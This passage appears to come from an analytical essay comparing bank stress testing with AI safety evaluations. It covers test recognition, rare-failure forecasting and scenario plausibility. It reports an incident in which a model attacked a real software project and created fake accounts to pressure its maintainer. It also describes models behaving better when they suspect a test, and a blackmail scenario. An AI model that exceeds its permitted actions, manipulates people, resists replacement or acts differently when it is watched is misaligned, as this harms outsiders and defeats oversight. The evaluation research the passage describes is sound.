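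The question has become urgent because models now often recognise tests. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Suppose a test would catch 90 percent of the faulty models that did not suspect it, and faulty models that did suspect it would always behave well. If 96 percent of faulty models suspect the test, it catches only 3.6 percent of them. If 20 of every 100 models are faulty, a pass then lowers the chance of a fault from 20 to 19.4 percent. This is the worst case, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it is, or believe it and behave no differently. But a developer who relies on the pass needs to show that the worst case does not apply.

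### When the target turned out to be real

The events of July 2026 make it harder to justify testers' common practice of discounting a failure because the model thought it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

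Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. A long-running agent periodically condenses its earlier work into notes for itself. The researchers took the notes from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the evaluation and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued the task, with another model simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

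The model attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found pointed to a simulated maintainer, the conclusion that would have allowed the attack to continue, and they call this motivated reasoning.

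In the other incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude had been falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Even so, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real.

So a model's belief that it was in a simulation does not fully excuse its misconduct. The belief may result from the model's wish to finish the task, though Summerfield and colleagues warn about such mentalistic language. A model that tends to reason this way could also conclude that real people are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated. But their replays were simulations too, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice.

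To see whether the incident was a freak event, they ran eight models through 100 invented cybersecurity challenges that offered a similar temptation.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
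| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored perfectly, but GPT-5.5 did so mostly because it ran into obstacles, so it might fail a test in which the attack was easier.

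Other models' scores are uncertain for different reasons. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might attack less often if they were real. The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment may misbehave less than it would in real use, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement in newer Claude models is real.

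### Estimating rare failures from ordinary samples

A developer who wants to know how often a failure will occur can avoid implausible scenarios by sampling ordinary conversations, but rare failures require a very large sample. If a tester finds no failures in n random conversations, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To rule out a rate of one in ten million, the tester would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

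Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to use much smaller samples. Instead of waiting for failures, they estimate for each request the probability p that the model will respond in the harmful way. If the harm is a particular piece of text, they can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, even when p is far too small for the text ever to appear in a sample. They then convert each probability into a score:

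score = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to a small sample and extend it. This means that −log p for the riskiest request shrinks by a constant factor (two in the example below) each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Number of requests | −log p of the riskiest request | Chance that this request produces the harm |
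|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A tester who had measured only the first two rows would have seen no harmful response and might have thought the model safe. Extrapolating the trend would have revealed the risk at 100,000 requests. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for requests about dangerous chemicals and for power-seeking actions, among others, and could predict risks at up to a thousand times as many requests as they had sampled.

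The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the sample and that future requests will come from the same population as past ones. The second assumption fails when attackers find a request that works and repeat it, or when a developer gives the model new tools. It also fails for kinds of situations missing from the sample. For example, a million recipe questions don't show what a model would do with an executive's secret. Implausible tests are most useful in these cases, although they don't measure how often a failure would occur.

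### Which conclusions a result can support

What an implausible test is worth depends on the claim that someone wants to base on it.

| Claim | Can an implausible test support it? |
|---|---|
| The system can behave this way | Yes, with one clear failure |
| A safeguard always prevents this behaviour | One failure refutes it, but passes cannot prove it |
| A particular feature of the scenario causes the failure | Yes, if the tester changes that feature and keeps the rest fixed |
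| One model is safer than another | Only if the tester did not tune the scenario to one of them, both were able to carry out the harm, and recognition of the test cannot explain the difference |
| This failure will happen a certain number of times a year | No, because the test does not measure how often the situation arises |
| The system is safe in ordinary use | No, and least of all if it recognised the test |

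The claims in the last two rows matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model. Even a plausible scenario supports a claim of safety only for the dangers it includes, as illustrated by the banks that passed their stress tests and soon needed rescue.

A tester can make a failure more informative by removing the odd parts of the scenario one at a time. At Summit Bridge, the tester could give the model a manager who might listen, then move the deadline to next month, then mix the emails about Kyle's affair in with a thousand dull ones. If the blackmail continues through all the changes, the tester has found a failure in a fairly ordinary office. If it stops when the manager is added, the developer has learned to make sure that a deployed model always has someone it can object to.

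## Bank scenarios and machine-learning adversaries compared

The bank method limits how far a scenario can be from the average, and GOAT limits how far a latent vector can be from typical ones. When the decoder is linear, limiting the latent vector's length (its distance from zero) is the same as applying the bank's limit.

### When the two limits coincide

Suppose a generative model draws each number in a list z from a standard bell curve, and a linear decoder turns the list into a scenario:

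r = μ + Az

where A is a table of fixed weights. The scenarios then have an average of μ and a covariance matrix S = AAᵀ. If there are as many latent numbers as factors and A can be inverted, the Mahalanobis formula becomes

D(r)² = (Az)ᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Az) = zᵀz

so a scenario's distance from the average equals the length of its list. Limiting the length to k therefore gives exactly the scenarios within Mahalanobis distance k. If there are more latent numbers than factors, several lists produce each scenario, and the shortest of them gives the distance.

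For the two-factor bank, such a decoder could be

growth shortfall = 2z₁
fall in house prices = 5z₁ + 8.66z₂

These weights reproduce the standard deviations of 2 and 10 and the correlation of 0.5. The bank's loss in millions of euros is then 11z₁ + 8.66z₂. Among lists (z₁, z₂) of length at most 3.46, (2.72, 2.14) gives the largest loss. It decodes into a shortfall of 5.4, a price fall of 32.2 and a loss of €48.5 million, which is the same scenario the bank method found.

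A variational autoencoder can learn a decoder like this from data if its networks are linear. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) shows that the best solution for a linear autoencoder of this kind matches probabilistic principal component analysis, which models data as a combination of a few hidden, normally distributed factors plus noise. Because of the noise, the match with the Mahalanobis region is only approximate.

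### What a non-linear decoder changes

Most decoders are non-linear, so the plausibility region no longer has to be an ellipse. For example, if a decoder sets the fall in share prices at 5 × e^z percent, limiting z to between −2 and 2 allows falls from 0.7 to 37 percent, with z = 0 giving a fall of 5 percent. This lopsided region can suit market data better than an ellipse. But the formula for the worst loss no longer applies, and a search can get stuck on a scenario that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall, so the tester should start the search from many different lists.

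The region also depends on the training run. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, show that models that describe the data equally well can give different latent distances. Two testers who use the same data and the same k can therefore accept different scenarios if the decoder is curved. This doesn't happen with a linear decoder, because the models can then differ only by a rotation of the latent space, which doesn't change distances.

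Syrota and colleagues solve this by measuring distance along the decoder's outputs instead of between the lists. This gives a stable measure of how different two partners are, but not of how common either one is, so it cannot replace a plausibility limit.

Latent numbers are also hard to interpret. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they usually don't correspond to recognisable quantities of motion, which makes it harder to request a particular scenario or check its physics. A tester who traces a failure to one latent number still has to find out what that number does, whereas a bank that traces a loss to the exchange rate can buy a currency option.

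### Why a limit of 3 fails in 64 dimensions

*Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) gives the average Euclidean length of a vector of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution as about √(d − ½), so the average length grows with the number of entries.

| Latent numbers | Average length | Share of lists no longer than 3 | Length that 99% of lists stay within |
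|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 98.9% | 3.0 |
| 16 | 3.94 | 8.7% | 5.7 |
| 64 | 7.97 | 4 in 10¹⁷ | 9.7 |

With 64 numbers, a limit of 3 excludes practically everything the model would ordinarily produce. The few remaining lists are unusually close to zero, and they may decode into partners as unlike the recorded ones as the plain grey picture was unlike a photograph. Economists can use a small radius because a factor at its expected value is still realistic, as in a recession with an unremarkable exchange rate. However, a cook who is average in every respect may not resemble any real cook.

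Raising the limit to 8 causes the opposite problem. An ordinary list of that length extends only about one standard deviation in any given direction, because its length is spread over 64 dimensions, but an adversary can point the whole list in the most harmful direction. If the decoder and the loss are linear, the result is an eight-standard-deviation event with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, even though the list has an ordinary length. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) warns that length alone cannot show that a list is typical. Seo and colleagues' extra penalties can catch lists with visible patterns, but a harmful direction need not have a visible pattern.

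A better approach combines the two traditions. The tester sets the list's component in the harmful direction to 3 and draws the rest at random. The list then has an ordinary length of about √(9 + 63), or 8.5, and a fully random list would have only a 0.13 percent chance of causing a worse loss. This is like fixing one of the bank's factors and letting the others vary as they usually do.

A non-linear decoder has no single harmful direction. The tester can instead draw 10,000 ordinary lists and count how many are at least as severe as the one the search found. If none are, the true share of such lists is probably below 3 in 10,000.

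These calculations assume that real examples follow the bell curve, which the tester should check. Meral and colleagues measured an image model that uses a list of 16 numbers for each patch of an image, and found an average length of 1.38 instead of the 3.94 expected from a bell curve. They also found that swapping the lengths of two similar images' lists barely changed the decoded picture, while swapping their directions changed it almost as much as replacing the whole list. If models of partners behave the same way, limiting length restrains an adversary less than it seems to.

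### The two traditions side by side

| | Bank scenarios | Machine-learning adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Source of plausibility | Decades of economic data with few crises, plus supervisors' judgment | Many recorded interactions, or a model trained on them |
| Measure of severity | Loss of capital | Regret, accident rate or a judge's score for misconduct |
| Who sets the threshold | A supervisor, partly by published rules | Usually the researchers or company running the test |
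| Must the other party act in good faith? | No other party has aims | Yes for a partner in a shared task, no for an attacker |
| What follows from a failure | The bank may have to hold more capital | The developer decides whether to retrain, add a safeguard, delay release or do nothing |

Quarterly data since the Second World War amount to about 320 observations, and only a few come from severe crises. A million recorded conversations would contain about 100 examples of something that happens once in 10,000 conversations. That is enough for a fair estimate of its rate, but only among the people who used the system at the time.

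Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, tries to get more out of scarce data by stretching past observations into more extreme ones. Each risk factor changes according to

new value = old value × s^κ, where κ = log(1 + old value) / log(1 + largest old value)

and s is above 1. With s = 2, an observation with factors of 9 and 2 becomes one with factors of 18 and 2.8. The largest factor grows most, so the stretched scenario keeps the combination that was already driving the loss. The method can produce losses larger than any in the data, provided that extreme events follow the pattern of the milder ones.

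Financial researchers have also begun to use generative models. *Machine Learning Based Stress Testing Framework for Indian Financial Market Portfolios* (2025) trains a variational autoencoder on past returns and samples stress scenarios from its latent space. This gives the tester more scenarios, but the model is still trained on the same past crises.

Banks and models also differ in how broadly the fix for a failed test protects them. Capital that a bank raises to withstand a hypothetical recession can also absorb losses from a cyberattack, so the supervisor can pick the wrong scenario and still make the bank safer. A developer who trains a model not to falsify accounts may have done nothing to stop it deleting backups. Choosing the right scenarios therefore matters more for models than for banks.

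### Preparing for a test and recognising it

If a scenario is published before the test, a bank can prepare for it. GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals, reports the objection that banks will shift into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. It also quotes former Federal Reserve vice chair Randal Quarles, who acknowledged in 2018 that some transactions might reduce losses in the test without reducing real risk.

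The nearest equivalent for a language model is training on known tests. A developer may do this deliberately, or published scenarios may end up in the training data. A model that recognises a test while taking it is more like a bank that temporarily improves its balance sheet just before the reporting date, a practice known as window dressing.

Withholding the scenarios until the test makes it harder for banks to prepare and for developers to train models on them. It does little to stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, because a model can do so even when the scenario is new to it. Using several scenarios and counting the worst result also works for both banks and models, and is easier with models because a tester can generate hundreds of variants.

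Supervisors could discourage window dressing by testing balance sheets from an unannounced past date. A tester can likewise hide audits among a model's ordinary tasks, but this works only if the audits look realistic. Supervisors don't need this kind of realism, because a loan's losses don't depend on whether the imagined recession looks real.

Another remedy is to lower the stakes. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook accepted that publishing draft scenarios could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets, but said that leaving capital requirements unchanged reduced the risk in that round. This remedy would work less well for machine-learning models, because a model that has learned to behave well under observation may do so even if the developer promises to ignore the result and the model has nothing to gain. Averaging two years of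 results, as the Federal Reserve plans to do, would be even less suitable, because a developer may release several different models in that time.

### A worked design for a coding assistant

The figures in this example are invented, except those for the bank loans. A company wants to release an assistant that edits files and runs commands on customers' computers. It needs to know how much damage the assistant might do next year in sessions with honest customers (attacks need a separate test).

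The testers collect candidate scenarios from session logs, support requests and their own ideas. They remove any in which no assistant could do well, such as one where the computer loses power before the assistant can act. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same order for traffic scenarios. Its method ranks any path that follows the road map above any that does not, and only then weighs danger against realism.

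One team estimates how often each situation will arise, without seeing any test results. Another team runs the assistant and measures severity, which is the share of runs that cause damage multiplied by the hours needed to repair it.

| Scenario | Plausibility (share of sessions) | Damaging runs × repair time | Severity (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test cannot pass, and the user forbids editing tests | 1 in 200 | 10% × 5 hours | 0.5 |
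| User asks for "old" branches of the code to be deleted but doesn't say which | 1 in 500 | 20% × 10 hours | 2 |
| Disk fills up while the program is being built | 1 in 2,000 | 5% × 20 hours | 1 |
| Test settings contain the password to the live database | 1 in 5,000 | 8% × 200 hours | 16 |
| Backup has silently failed before a database change | 1 in 40,000 | 15% × 400 hours | 60 |
| Safety check blocks an urgent hospital update, and nobody is reachable | 1 in 2,000,000 | 40% × 1,000 hours | 400 |
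| Assistant learns that a manager will replace it and finds the manager's secret | 1 in 50,000,000 | 30% × 500 hours | 150 |

The testers discard every scenario that is both less plausible and less severe than another. They drop the full disk because the vague request about branches is more common and more harmful. They also drop the manager's secret because the hospital update is more plausible and more severe. The remaining five form what economists call a Pareto front, where any scenario that is more severe than another is also less plausible.

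The testers then report the worst result at three plausibility levels. The table shows the verdict under two policies. One allows a loss of 25 hours at every level. The other allows 5, 50 and 500 hours, on the view that customers can tolerate larger losses if they are rarer.

| Lowest plausibility accepted | Worst scenario | Severity (hours) | Verdict with a limit of 25 hours | Verdict with limits of 5, 50 and 500 hours |
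|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | Vague request about branches | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 in 100,000 | Failed backup | 60 | Fail | Fail |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | Blocked hospital update | 400 | Fail | Pass |

If the limit stays constant, accepting rarer scenarios can turn a pass into a fail but not a fail into a pass. The assistant fails only at the middle level when the limits rise. A company that tested only the most ordinary and most extreme cases would therefore miss the problem with backups.

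The bank loan study is a precedent for reporting several levels. For the riskier franc borrowers, *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* reports the worst case as a profit of €15,400 at distance 2, a loss of €26,084 at distance 4 and a loss of €136,000 at distance 6. The €80,000 of capital behind the loans would cover the loss at distance 4 but not the one at distance 6.

Nie and colleagues make such choices easier for generated traffic. They train one model that favours danger and another that favours realism, then blend the two models' weights in any proportion the tester chooses. A model trained with a single fixed balance would give the tester only one point on the front.

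The verdict at the middle level depends on an uncertain estimate of how often the failed-backup situation arises. Suppose the assistant caused damage in 6 of 40 runs with the failed backup. The true rate is then probably between 7 and 29 percent, which puts the severity between 28 and 116 hours. That whole range is above the constant limit. But if the situation arises once in 200,000 sessions instead of once in 40,000, it is excluded from the middle level. The worst scenario there is then the live-database password, with a severity of 16 hours, and the assistant passes under both policies. Counting how often customers' backups fail would therefore help settle the verdict more than running the assistant again.

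A less severe scenario may need fixing before the worst one. In a million sessions, the request about branches would require about 4,000 hours of repairs, the failed backup 1,500 and the hospital update 200. The full-disk scenario, though discarded, would require 500, so the company should leave it out of the worst-case report but keep it on the list of faults to repair.

### Where the analogy fails

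Recessions are not aimed at a particular bank's weaknesses, so the frequency of past recessions is some evidence, though thin, of how often they will happen. An attacker who finds a request that works will repeat it, so the past frequency of that request is a weaker guide to its future frequency. A test with a cooperative partner also needs a rule that bank scenarios do not, such as requiring the partner to be competent or rational, to exclude sabotage.

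A bank also doesn't have to react to the imagined recession in a stress test, because the supervisor calculates losses from the bank's loans and other holdings. In a safety audit, the target reads the scenario and decides what to do, so the result can change if it suspects a test. A closer banking equivalent would be a live drill in which traders respond to invented prices, since they too might behave differently if they knew it was a drill.

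The people in an economy do have intentions, however, and can react to a test's results. If depositors learn that a bank did badly, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure the test warned of. Publishing a scenario that defeats a language model carries a similar risk, because it shows attackers what to try. A government can reassure depositors by offering banks public money, as the United States did in 2009. A developer has no equivalent, but it can withhold the details of an attack until it has fixed the weakness.
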